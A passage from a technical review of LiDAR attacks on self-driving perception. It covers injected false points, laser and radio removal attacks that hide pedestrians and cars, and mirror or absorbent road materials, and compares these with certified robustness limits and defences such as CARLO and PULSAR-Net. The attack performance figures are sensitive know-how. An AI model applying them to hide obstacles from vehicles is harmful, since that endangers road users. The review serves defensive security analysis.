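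Pulse fingerprinting lets a sensor check whether an echo comes from its own laser. The XT32 appears to send two pulses for every measurement and vary the gap between them, accepting an echo only if it has the right gap. Random pulses sometimes have the right gap by chance, which explains the 113 false points. A more complicated pulse pattern would be harder to match, but it would need more pulses. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each pulse would have to be weaker, shortening the sensor's range.

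Chosen-pattern injection has worked on at least one sensor besides the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* credits *PLA-LiDAR* with demonstrating it on the RS-16, which wasn't among the nine sensors. *PLA-LiDAR* controlled the pattern's shape to create false objects and to hide real ones, and tested its attacks on three detectors. These results suggest that an attacker can choose a pattern on sensors that fire one laser at a time, on a fixed schedule, without checking the echo. The nine-LiDAR study couldn't include the private LiDARs that companies such as Waymo build for their own robotaxis, so it doesn't show which features those have.

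### What the placement errors mean

Even on the VLP-16, false points don't land exactly where the attacker wants them. The study measured an error of 10 cm within a scan and 35 cm between scans, which correspond to timing errors of about 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. These errors shift the points only along the ray.

The error within a scan puts each point slightly in front of or behind the intended surface, so a false car looks rough, but its outline remains visible. The error between scans moves the whole car nearer or farther without changing its shape. At ten scans a second, a jump of 35 cm from one scan to the next looks like a speed of 3.5 m/s, so a stationary false car might seem to jerk back and forth.

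Object detectors tolerate these errors well. The researchers added a false car to driving scenes from the KITTI dataset, at 15 distances from 0 to 14 m, and shifted its points by the measured errors. Five detectors trained on KITTI reported an object there in 80% to 100% of cases. The test was lenient, because any overlap between the detected box and the false car counted as success. Still, an attacker with this much control doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the attack can supply all of the roughly 2,000 points that a real car close ahead would return.

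Timing randomization had a much larger effect. With the errors measured on the newer sensors, the average success rate for the same five detectors fell to between 16% and 34%. The detector's training data mattered even more. The PointPillars detector still reported the false car in 90% of cases when trained on the Lyft driving dataset and 100% when trained on nuScenes, compared with 16% when trained on Waymo data and 10% for the version used in Baidu's Apollo driving software.

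### How few points can fool a detector

A few dozen false points can be enough to create a false obstacle if the attacker places them well. Cao and colleagues first tried spoofing without any planning. They added false points recorded in indoor laser experiments to road data released by Baidu, then ran the scans through Baidu's Apollo software. Replaying the recorded points produced no false obstacle, and neither did injecting them at 100 different angles around the car. Apollo also reported no obstacle in any of 100 random patterns of 160 points each, placed 4 to 6 m ahead of the car.

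They then used full knowledge of Apollo's detector to search for positions where no more than 60 points would create a false obstacle, which 160 random points had failed to do. An ordinary optimization method succeeded only 30% of the time, because it often got stuck on patterns that no small adjustment could improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from leaving a junction.

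The attack depended heavily on the detector and the scene. Sun and colleagues created 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them worked on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. The team therefore looked for a weakness that all three detectors shared. A car behind another car may return only a few dozen points, because the front car blocks most of the rays. Detectors learn to recognise cars from such fragments, but they don't check whether anything is blocking the view.

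An attacker can copy the points of a mostly hidden car and place them 5 to 8 m ahead of the target vehicle, where nothing blocks the view. In tests on about 15,000 point clouds from KITTI, this fooled all three detectors more than 80% of the time with 60 points. A real car at that distance would return more than 30 times as many. The attack required no knowledge of the detector's internal workings.

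The nine-LiDAR study found that even fewer points can fool some detectors. It simulated stronger and weaker fingerprinting by keeping only a random selection of a false car's points. With about 100 points left, close to the XT32's 113, the success rate fell by only 3% on average. Detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes recognised the car from as few as 10 points. The same sensitivity helps them find real cars that are mostly hidden, so it isn't simply a flaw that better training could remove.

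Adding a camera doesn't necessarily protect against false points. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a car it detects could be anywhere in a frustum, the wedge of space that spreads out from the camera through the car's outline in the image. In the frustum attack that Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, the false points lie inside a real car's frustum but at a different distance, so the camera image appears to confirm the false position. Their simulations moved the points randomly forwards, sideways and upwards to model an attacker's limited accuracy. According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, this overstated the real errors, especially forwards and upwards, and so tended to make the simulated attacks less successful.

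### False points at driving speed

Most of these counts come from stationary sensors a few metres from the attacker, and a moving car is much harder to attack. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a VLP-32c on a car driving at 60 km/h on a private road and injected a false wall at a fixed place in front of the car.

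| Distance from the car to the false wall | Average number of false points | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° |

The maximum of 1,016 points is about a tenth of what the earlier study injected into a stationary sensor of the same model. It occurred at 20 to 30 m, just before the car would have to brake, since its braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m. The VLP-32c's simultaneous firing gave little protection here. It prevents an attacker from setting the two points of a pair separately, but neighbouring points on a wall are at nearly the same distance.

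Sato and colleagues also tested the false wall on a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle approached at 15 km/h, stopped in front of the wall, and stayed there while the attack continued. The vehicle's detector grouped nearby points into obstacles without using a neural network. An attacker therefore didn't need to imitate a learned object class, and any sufficiently dense group of points in the road could stop the vehicle.

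False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) simulates an attacker at 100 places along each of three routes and moves the false points over time so that the estimated position drifts. The attack's average success rate was 87.2%, 3.8 times that of a stationary false wall. Point-count certificates for classifiers don't cover this failure, even for a small number of points, because they certify a label and not a position.

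### False points without a laser

On the VLP-16, radio waves can inject more points than any laser has so far. Wires in a LiDAR's receiving circuits act as unintended antennas, so a strong radio signal can create a voltage that looks like an echo. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin and colleagues used this effect to inject more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16. The points formed a ring around the sensor because radio waves affect the circuit whichever way the laser is pointing. With finer control over the signal, they also produced the shape of a pedestrian on the VLP-16 and the RS-16.

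Jin and colleagues describe this as five times the capability of earlier laser attacks, which they put at under 3,000 points and less than 35° of azimuth at the same rotation speed. But the nine-LiDAR study had already injected over 6,000 points across more than 80°, so the improvement over the strongest laser attack is closer to 2.5 times, assuming similar rotation speeds. Radio attacks need less precise aiming, but Jin and colleagues give their range as 4 m, compared with more than 30 m for lasers.

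### Checking whether a false object makes sense

Several defences check for signs that no real object could produce. CARLO, which Sun and colleagues introduced together with their attack, tests whether a detected car blocks the laser as a solid object should. If 60 false points make a car appear 6 m ahead, most of the rays that should hit it return from the road or the objects behind it instead. CARLO checks for empty space inside the detected box and for points farther back in the box's frustum. It reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%.

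The same paper also proposes SVF, a detector that learns this relationship from the LiDAR's view of the scene. In that view, the points form an image with one position for each ray, so gaps in a supposedly solid car are easy to notice. SVF reduced the attack success rate to 2.3%.

Both results assumed that the attacker could inject at most 200 points. An attacker who can change every ray that would hit a car leaves no gaps for CARLO to detect, and the nine-LiDAR study showed that this is possible on the VLP-16. Sun and colleagues had expected CARLO to withstand attackers who knew about it, because it relies on physical laws, but an attacker with enough points can imitate a solid car without violating those laws. On sensors that prevent attackers from injecting a chosen pattern, the scattered points are more likely to leave gaps, so occlusion checks may still be useful.

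ADoPT, published in 2023, follows groups of points through consecutive scans and looks for groups that don't move like a real object. On nuScenes data, it detected more than 85% of spoofed objects with a false positive rate below 10%. Such a check could detect irregularities like the 35 cm jumps measured on the VLP-16. But a false positive rate of even a few percent is a serious problem if the vehicle ignores flagged objects, since a flagged object might be a real car.

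Preventing the injection at the sensor avoids this trade-off. The nine-LiDAR study recommends timing randomization most strongly, because it costs little, poses no risk to eyes and doesn't reduce the sensor's range. Sato and colleagues also recommend it against synchronized injection, and ask manufacturers to randomize the timing as much as they can.

### How the counts compare with the certificates

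PointCert can certify at most 200 additions to a cloud of 10,000 points, and PointGuard can certify at most 86 modifications to a cloud of 2,048 points, or 4.2%. The next table compares both limits with the injection counts, but only by size, since nobody has run either certificate on data from these sensors.

| Sensor | False points | Multiple of PointCert's limit of 200 | Share changed, as a multiple of PointGuard's 4.2% |
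|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 19,182 | 96 | 19 |
| VLP-32c | 9,711 | 49 | 20 |
| VLP-16 | 6,523 | 33 | 23 |
| Helios | 3,203 | 16 | 4.6 |
| L515 | 321 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| XT32 | 113 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| OS1-32 | 28 | 0.1 | 10 |

The last column matters more for a certificate that covers a single object, because only rays that cross the object's box can place false points inside it, even though an attacker may inject 6,523 points in total. On the Waymo grid, about 2,060 rays hit the rear of a car 10 m away. An attack that changed 80% of them would modify about 1,650 points, while PointCert covers at most 20 modifications and PointGuard about 90.

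The XT32 is the only sensor designed for driving that had a low result for a reason other than the wrong laser. Changing 2.1% of the same car's points would affect about 43 points, which is within PointGuard's limit but more than twice PointCert's. This result depends on the attack, because Sato and colleagues later bypassed the XT32's fingerprinting with a removal attack. The OS1-32's 43.8% applies to a strip only 0.72° wide, which covers about 7% of the car's width at 10 m, so the attack would change roughly 3% of the car's points.

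The published guarantees are for objects with 10,000 points, but a false car appears on a stretch of road that may return very few. PointCert guarantees the correct label for 79% of its test objects after 100 additions, and its upper limit is 200. That range includes the early attacks, which used 60 false points in 2019 and 200 in 2020. But if the stretch of road returned 200 points, PointCert would have eight groups of 25 and could certify at most four additions, while PointGuard could certify about eight. Both limits are well below the 60 points of the 2019 attack. The classifier would also need a label for empty road, which the 40 object categories in the published tests don't include.

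## How many real points can a laser remove?

A laser can remove nearly every point in a sector wide enough to hide a car or a pedestrian. The highest published count is about 19,000 points in one scan. Researchers have described three ways of hiding an object. The Physical Removal Attack moves real returns so close to the sensor that the system discards them, and high-frequency removal scatters them to random distances. Both have worked on real sensors and remove too many points for any published certificate to cover. The Object Removal Attack has been shown only in simulation. It moves at most 200 of an object's points to somewhere behind it, and a certificate could cover some of its milder cases.

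### Moving returns into the discarded range

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues introduced the Physical Removal Attack, which exploits the filter that discards echoes from very close range. The attacker's laser creates a false echo inside that range that is stronger than the real one. The sensor keeps the false echo, the filter deletes it, and the ray produces no point in the scan.

Setting the software's cut-off to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because the VLP-16 also has an internal cut-off of 40 cm, and users usually can't change such settings. Cao and colleagues tried all three of the VLP-16's return modes, including the one that records two echoes per ray, and the real points disappeared in each. They explain that the false echo was so strong that the sensor registered no other.

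Indoors, the attack removed 80 points per degree of azimuth, which is every ray on the VLP-16 at a step of 0.2°. The number of points removed grew steadily as the attacked sector widened to 45°, or 3,600 points, and became less stable beyond that. Small objects require removing far fewer points. A traffic cone 3 m away returned about 100, and attacking a 6° sector removed them all. Cao and colleagues simulated the attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, 6 to 28 m away. An 8° sector was enough to erase the pedestrians completely, and a 24° sector was enough to erase the vehicles.

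They also tested the attack on a moving LiDAR, mounted first on a small robot approaching a pedestrian and then on a car approaching a traffic cone. The table gives the success rate under three definitions of success.

| LiDAR and target | All points removed | At least 95% removed | At least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a robot, pedestrian | 85.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| On a car, traffic cone | 83.6% | 89.1% | 92.7% |

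The paper's main result, 92.7%, comes from a test in which the car drove at only about 5 km/h and started 5 m from the cone, so it is weak evidence about normal traffic. Imprecise aiming caused most of the failures.

CARLO, the occlusion check designed to reject injected cars, made this attack slightly easier. A detector can sometimes recognise a car from the few points the attack leaves, but CARLO may wrongly reject such a sparse car as fake. With CARLO, the average sector needed to hide a vehicle shrank from 8.77° to 7.98°.

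Looking for the gap left by the attack works better. An attack that empties a sector leaves a range of azimuths with no points at any height, which rarely happens otherwise. Cao and colleagues flagged every gap wider than 1°. This caught all 611 attacked scans from their VLP-16, with false alarms in none of 75 normal scans and 0.02% of about 7,480 KITTI scenes. The check can warn a vehicle that something is wrong in one direction, but it can't recover the missing points. It would probably also miss high-frequency removal, which leaves false points scattered across the sector.

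### Scattering returns to random distances

The Physical Removal Attack requires the attacker to predict when the LiDAR will fire, so randomizing the timing stops it. *WIP*, a short 2023 workshop paper by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, introduced high-frequency removal, which hides objects using rapid pulses that aren't synchronized with the LiDAR. On nearly every ray in the affected sector, the sensor records either a random distance or one so short that it discards the point, so a car or person appears as scattered noise instead of a surface.

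The same team also ran the Physical Removal Attack with its own, stronger equipment, which allows a direct comparison.

| Sensor | Attack | Points changed | Share of points in the sector | Sector width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Physical Removal Attack | 6,621 | 96.9% | 85.4° |
| VLP-16 | High-frequency removal | 5,358 | 78.1% | 85.8° |
| VLP-32c | Physical Removal Attack | 9,711 | 82.9% | 73.2° |
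| VLP-32c | High-frequency removal | 8,778 | 72.2% | 76.0° |
| Unnamed newer sensor | High-frequency removal | 19,182 | 79.9% | 81.7° |

The unnamed sensor is almost certainly the Livox Horizon, because the nine-LiDAR study later published the same count and percentage for it. The sensor's timing randomization prevented the Physical Removal Attack but not high-frequency removal.

On the two older sensors, high-frequency removal changed a smaller share of the points, but enough to hide cars. Sato and colleagues tested the attack on a VLP-16 with five cars parked about 5 m in front of the sensor. The detector in Baidu's Apollo software found all five without the attack and none during it, in 100 consecutive scans over ten seconds. They report that the attack can remove more than 72% of the points in a 10 × 10 m area. The best earlier attack that needed no synchronization, from 2017, used continuous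 light instead of pulses and hid a 41 × 42 cm metal plate for less than four seconds.

### Getting past pulse fingerprinting

Pulse fingerprinting, where the sensor accepts only echoes with the right gap between two pulses, is a better defence. On two sensors with this feature, the Hesai XT32 and AT128, the ordinary high-frequency removal attack removed at most about 20% of the points. Firing pulses faster would match the gap by chance more often, but it overheats the attacker's laser, and the light becomes too weak to replace the real echo.

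*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato and colleagues, presents a way around this limit called adaptive high-frequency removal. The attack detects the LiDAR's light to estimate when the LiDAR is scanning the target, and fires at the higher rate only then, so the laser can cool during the rest of the rotation. The attacker doesn't need to know when each ray fires, so the attack requires much less information than the Physical Removal Attack.

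In an indoor test, adaptive removal erased the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high, removing 100% of them on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. At least 95% of KITTI objects more than 6 m away would fit in this sector. Results for wider sectors differed greatly between the two sensors.

| Sector width | Removed on the AT128 | Removed on the XT32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 97% |
| 20° | 100% | 96% |
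| 30° | 99% | 78% |
| 40° | 98% | 58% |
| 50° | 90% | 47% |
| 60° | 90% | 38% |

For the XT32, the sector width multiplied by the removal rate stays at about 23° from 30° onwards, so widening the sector spreads roughly the same number of removed points over a larger area. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline in removal rate to overheating, which affects the attack on the XT32 more because that sensor requires a higher pulse rate. The XT32's fingerprinting therefore limits how wide an area the attack can clear, but the attack can still easily cover a single car or pedestrian. Outdoors, Apollo's detector missed a real car 12 m from the XT32 in 98% of cases over 15 seconds.

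### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

In the same paper, Sato and colleagues tested removal on a real road. A person drove a car carrying the LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m from the attacker's device. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. They used ordinary high-frequency removal against the Horizon and the adaptive version against the AT128, and paired each LiDAR with a different detector. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 km/h, and how often it found the pedestrian without an attack.

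| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: missed under attack | Horizon: found without attack | AT128: missed under attack | AT128: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
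| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The paper's abstract claims a success rate of at least 96% at distances down to 20 m, the car's braking distance at 60 km/h. That figure comes from ordinary high-frequency removal on the Horizon. In those runs, the attack removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 m and 97% to 100% farther away. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective. The detector seemed to need only a few points to detect a person, since Sato and colleagues estimate that at least 95% must disappear before it reliably misses one.

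The adaptive attack hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 m, but at 20 to 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian in half the frames with or without the attack. Within 10 m, the detector found the pedestrian more often in the attacked runs than in the normal ones. The AT128 runs are therefore good evidence that the attack works at long range, but little evidence about its effect near the braking distance.

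Sato and colleagues attribute most of the decline to scans in which the attack didn't fire. It fires only if its receiver has detected the LiDAR's light in that scan, and the rays of a distant LiDAR are so far apart that they sometimes miss the receiver. The same problem explains the few failures with the parked car. It can't be the whole explanation on the road, though, because the rays are farthest apart at long range, where the attack never failed. The researchers expect that an attacker could largely solve the problem, so it would be unwise to rely on missed detections as a defence.

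They also tested high-frequency removal on the small Autoware vehicle from the false-wall test as it drove itself towards an inflatable copy of an SUV at up to 5 km/h. The vehicle stopped 7 m from the copy without the attack, but drove into it when attacked.

### Moving a few points out of the box

The Object Removal Attack uses far fewer points. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can change at most 200 points within 10° of azimuth, the best published capability at the time. The simulated attack picks some of an object's points at random and moves each one farther along its ray, until it is outside the box that a detector should draw around the object. This leaves fewer points on the object and adds new ones behind it.

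The attack's original algorithm moves existing points out of the object's box and adds none to it. Later papers describe the attack differently. Sato and colleagues' workshop paper describes it as injecting false points inside the box, and Cao and colleagues describe points scattered around the box.

Hau and colleagues applied the attack to cars, pedestrians and cyclists in 3,769 KITTI scenes. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones. These are the scores of one detector, PointRCNN, on objects of moderate difficulty.

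| Points moved, at most | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
| 40 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 24.4 |
| 100 | 41.0 | 28.5 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 9.4 |

Moving 10 points on pedestrians and cyclists barely changed the results of a second detector, Point-GNN, but moving 200 lowered its score for cyclists from 64.4 to 3.7. The attack affects small objects most because they have few points. On the Waymo grid, about 160 rays would hit a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 20 m, so an attacker able to move 200 points could move all of them. Objects close to the car were much harder to hide.

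Hau and colleagues left physical tests to future work. Their attack relies on the sensor keeping the strongest echo, because a sensor that kept the nearest echo would still record the object. Later attacks on real sensors have moved all of an object's points far away or into the range that the sensor discards, so the basic principle works outside simulation.

### How many rays a sector holds

The same attacks could remove more points from a denser sensor than the VLP-16 counts suggest. On the Waymo grid, a 20° sector contains about 147 azimuth steps (20 / 0.1358), or at most about 9,400 rays with 64 beams. The sector covers 5.6% of a full rotation, but its ray count is about 47 times the 200 deletions that PointCert can certify in a cloud of 10,000 points. A 45° sector would hold about 21,200 rays.

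Nobody has published a removal test on Waymo's own LiDAR, so these are counts of exposed rays, not measured removals. An attack that covered only 16° vertically, like the adaptive attack in the indoor test, would reach about 7,500 of the 9,400 rays if the beams were evenly spaced.

For a certificate that covers one object, only those of these rays that hit the object matter. The rear of a car, 1.8 m wide, fits inside a 20° sector at any distance beyond about 5 m, so the attack can reach every point on it. The next table is for an attack that removes 96% of those points, the rate measured on the XT32. It uses the earlier certificate limits for deletions with a unanimous vote.

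| Distance | Points on the car | Removed | Left | PointCert's limit | PointGuard's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 2,060 | 1,980 | 80 | 41 | about 640 |
| 20 m | about 510 | 490 | 20 | 10 | about 155 |
| 40 m | about 130 | 125 | 5 | 2 | about 40 |
| 75 m | about 37 | 35 | 2 | 0 | about 8 |

PointGuard has the higher limit, but the attack removes about three times that many points at the first three distances and four times as many at 75 m. PointGuard can certify the loss of less than a third of a car's points, so even the 78.1% that ordinary high-frequency removal achieved on the VLP-16 would far exceed its limit.

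### Deletion, addition or modification?

The type of change affects the certificate's limit. The next table classifies the attacks for a sensor that records one echo per ray.

| Attack | In the object's own cloud | In the cloud of the whole scan |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Removal Attack | deletion | deletion |
| High-frequency and adaptive removal | mostly deletion, with a few false points | mostly modification |
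| Object Removal Attack | deletion | modification |

The Physical Removal Attack is the simplest case, provided that P′ is the cloud after the close-range filter. PointCert then covers twice as many deletions as modifications. The difference is much larger for PointGuard, which can certify about 155 deletions but only about 20 modifications for the car at 20 m.

These higher limits don't fully apply to high-frequency removal, because some of the random distances fall inside the object's box. If the false distances were spread evenly over 120 m, about 4% of the rays through a car 4.5 m long would produce a point inside its box. The car at 20 m would lose its 510 real points and gain about 19 false ones. This lowers PointCert's limit only slightly, since each false point affects only one more group. PointGuard's high limit for deletions no longer applies, because it holds only if the attacker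 can't create new subsamples.

None of the attacks consists only of additions. Even in the later description of the Object Removal Attack, which places false points inside the box, a false return on a ray that hits the object replaces the real return, so it counts as a modification. It would count as an addition only if the sensor kept both returns or the ray had no real return.

The Object Removal Attack is the only one of the three that can stay within a certificate. Moving 10 points out of the box of a car 20 m away causes 10 deletions, which is PointCert's limit. PointGuard could cover all 200 deletions at 10 m, up to about 155 at 20 m and about 40 at 40 m. But these limits are highest for large, close objects, which are hard for the attack to hide anyway. Distant pedestrians and cyclists are the easiest to hide, and they have too few points for a useful certificate.

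### Why a vote cannot bring back the label

PointCert and PointGuard rely on the votes of unchanged points, and removal leaves too few of them. The car at 20 m has enough points to fill about 20 of PointCert's groups with 25 each. With only 20 points left after removal, each group would have one on average, and about a third would be empty and cast no vote. The base classifier would have to recognise a car from one or two points. The car at 40 m would have five points left, and PointGuard needs 16 per subsample, so it couldn't classify the car at all.

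A better classifier wouldn't solve this. Suppose an attack removes every point of a car in one scan and every point of a pedestrian in another. Both object clouds are then empty, so any classifier based only on the object's cloud must give them the same answer, whether or not it uses voting. The gap check may still detect from the surrounding points that something is missing, but a driving system has to get the object's identity and distance from another source.

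### Recovering the points from the full waveform

The real echo still reaches the sensor during these attacks. A LiDAR records how much light arrives at each moment after a pulse. This record is called the full waveform. The sensor then picks one peak from it, usually the strongest, and discards the rest. Under high-frequency removal, the chosen peak usually comes from the attacker, but the waveform may still contain a weaker peak from the real object.

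*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the discarded data to rebuild the point cloud. Its neural network, PULSAR-Net, also uses simultaneous firing, where a sensor measures several rays at once. A false pulse appears at the same moment in all the waveforms recorded together, while real echoes usually arrive at different times because the rays hit objects at different distances. The network removes the parts of each waveform that look like attack pulses, and the sensor's usual method then picks the strongest remaining peak.

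The researchers trained PULSAR-Net entirely on waveforms simulated from nuScenes and KITTI scans. They simulated an attack on the 90° in front of the vehicle, with pulses at irregular intervals and varying strengths. Without a defence, only about 3% of the points stayed within 0.5 m of their true distance. With five rays measured at once, PULSAR-Net restored 86% of the points on nuScenes and 90% on KITTI. Measuring more rays at once hardly improved these results.

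Measuring one ray at a time gave the PointPillars detector an average score of only 0.9 out of 100 on nuScenes, compared with 63.3 for five rays and 69.9 without an attack. The network still restored 68% of the points, but restoring most of them isn't enough if the rest are scattered through the scene.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested the network under real high-frequency removal, on a LiDAR they had built with a major manufacturer. The sensor measured 96 rays at once. The tests covered vehicles about 3 to 59 m away, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h. With the best of three detectors, the system recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving, when the defence is most needed.

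The method needs the full waveform, which most LiDARs measure but don't output. It also needs a sensor that measures several rays at once, and the three commercial sensors that Yoshida and colleagues list measure between 8 and 32. The method assumes that an attacker can't send different pulses to different receivers in the same sensor, which would require aiming several very thin beams at a moving LiDAR. It runs at about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, fast enough for a typical driving system.

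PULSAR-Net may create objects that aren't there, and the researchers didn't measure how often this happens on the road. They recommend switching it on only after a separate detector has found an attack, and using the restored points to slow down or reach a safe place. They didn't test it against the Physical Removal Attack.

A point-count certificate would still offer little protection after reconstruction. The 86% includes every point restored to within 0.5 m of its true distance, but the perturbation size includes any point that is off by even a centimetre. Even if only the other 14% had changed, a car at 20 m would have about 70 modified points, while the limits are 5 for PointCert and about 20 for PointGuard.

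## How many points are lost to occlusion, mirrors and absorbent surfaces?

Mirrors and nearer objects can remove every point on a small object without a laser. In tests on five LiDARs, mirror sheets removed on average 96.5% to 99.8% of the points that bare road would have returned. Dark paint weakens a car's returns, but the car loses a point only if the return becomes too weak to detect. A certificate can cover a partial loss, such as when a road sign hides an eighth of a car. But a gap in the road points can make a detector report a car on an empty road, and a certificate for an object's own points doesn't cover that error.

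### How a return disappears without a laser

The most common cause of missing points is occlusion, where a nearer object blocks the ray. If a van stands between the sensor and a car, the rays that would have hit the car return from the van instead. The region behind the van, which no ray reaches, is called a LiDAR shadow. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, name distance and surface material as other causes.

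Asphalt and cloth scatter light in many directions, so some of it goes back to the sensor. A mirror reflects light in one direction, usually away from the sensor. If the deflected pulse meets nothing, the ray produces no point. If it hits a wall, some light may return via the mirror. The sensor assumes the light travelled in a straight line, so it records a false point behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) gives the distance to this point as the distance to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the wall. With a mirror 10 m away and a wall 4 m from the mirror, the false point appears at 14 m. Clear glass lets much of the light through, so the return may come from whatever is behind the glass.

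A dark surface absorbs most of the pulse. According to *SurfFill* (2025), a method for filling gaps in LiDAR scans, the sensor records no measurement if the return is too weak to distinguish from background noise.

| What happens to the ray | In the cloud of the object it should have hit | In the cloud of the whole scan |
|---|---|---|
| A nearer object blocks it | deletion | modification |
| A mirror deflects it and no light returns | deletion | deletion |
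| A mirror deflects it to another surface and light returns | deletion | modification |
| The surface absorbs too much of it | deletion | deletion |

These losses count as deletions only if the points would have been there without the attack. A black car that always returns few points has no deletions, but its clean cloud is small, and so is its certified perturbation size. The same is true of a car behind a van that happens to be parked there. But if an attacker parks the van there to hide the car, the missing points are deletions.

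### Dark paint and clothing

Dark car colours can absorb up to 95% of LiDAR light, according to *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, a publication of the engineering society SAE. The share of points lost can differ from the share of light absorbed, because the sensor records a point whenever the return is strong enough to detect.

For a surface wider than the laser beam, the returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. The maximum range therefore grows with the square root of reflectivity. A dark surface that reflects 5% of the light returns a sixteenth as much as a pale one that reflects 80%, so the sensor stops detecting it at a quarter of the distance. If the pale surface disappeared at 200 m, the dark one would disappear at 50 m, but up to 50 m both would return the same number of points.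 This calculation ignores gloss and weather.

Park, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, devoted one of their four road tests to the colour of the car in front and list object reflectivity among the factors that may degrade LiDAR performance. Lee, Hibbard and colleagues (2023), in *White paper on LiDAR performance against selected Automotive Paints*, tested paints common in Singapore but measured the intensity of the returns, which doesn't show how many points a car loses.

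Rain can push a dark car below the detection threshold. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars on a rainy day, a white one with a normal number of points and a black one with almost none. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen. The paper simulates them by dropping each point in an object's box with a probability of 0.5. An attack that removed half of a car's points would exceed both certificates' limits, which are about 2% for PointCert and 31% for PointGuard.

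There is less evidence about clothing. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, which concerns sensors on farm robots, cites an international standard that requires the clothing and visible skin of pedestrian dummies to reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light. Tests with these dummies therefore reveal little about people in more absorbent clothes. Visible colour may also be a poor guide to how much near-infrared light clothing reflects. *A Color-Based Multispectral Imaging Approach for a Human Detection Camera* starts from the hypothesis that common fibres and dyes reflect near-infrared light strongly, in which case even a black coat could produce a strong LiDAR return.

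### How much of a car can a road sign hide?

The earlier ray-count estimate also gives the number of points lost to occlusion. Suppose a car is 20 m away, with about 510 rays on its rear, and a square sign 30 cm wide stands directly in the line of sight. The next table compares the number of points lost with the earlier deletion limits for this car, which assume a unanimous vote.

| Distance to the sign | Rays blocked | Share of the car's points | PointCert's limit: 10 | PointGuard's limit: about 155 |
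|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 70 | 13% | exceeded | within |
| 5 m | about 275 | 54% | exceeded | exceeded |

Moving the sign from 10 m to 5 m doubles the width and height of its shadow on the car, so it hides four times as many points. The car has about 440 points left when the sign is at 10 m, and PointGuard's certificate could still hold. At 5 m, fewer than half of the car's original points remain, too few for either certificate to hold.

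PointCert could cover the loss of a patch about 23 cm square from the car's rear, and PointGuard could cover the loss of about 0.8 m². These areas stay roughly the same for cars at other distances, because the number of lost points each certificate can cover shrinks along with the number of points on the car. Very distant cars are an exception, since PointCert can't cover the loss of even one point from the car at 75 m.

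The comparison assumes that the car's point cloud doesn't include the sign's own points. If the software groups them with the car, they replace the lost points, and the attack counts as modifying points rather than deleting them. PointGuard's limit then falls from about 155 points to about 20, and even the sign at 10 m affects more points than that.

### Removing points from the road

Shadow Hack, an attack by Kobayashi and colleagues, creates a false detection rather than hiding an object. Flat material on the road leaves a hole in the point cloud that resembles a car's shadow, and the detector reports a car there.

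The researchers compared mirror sheets, infrared cut film and infrared-absorbing cloth using five LiDARs at distances of 1 to 14 m. At each distance, they recorded ten scans and calculated the removal rate by comparing the number of points on the material with the number on bare asphalt.

| Sensor | Mirror sheet, average | Infrared cut film | Infrared-absorbing cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 99.8% | 97.5% on average | 99.5% on average |
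| OS0-64 | 98.3% | 97.2% on average | below 10% at most distances |
| OS1-64 | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | below 10% at most distances |
| QT128 | 96.5% | about 100% at 5–7 m, often below 50% elsewhere | below 10% at most distances |
| M1 | 99.0% | 88.5% on average | low |

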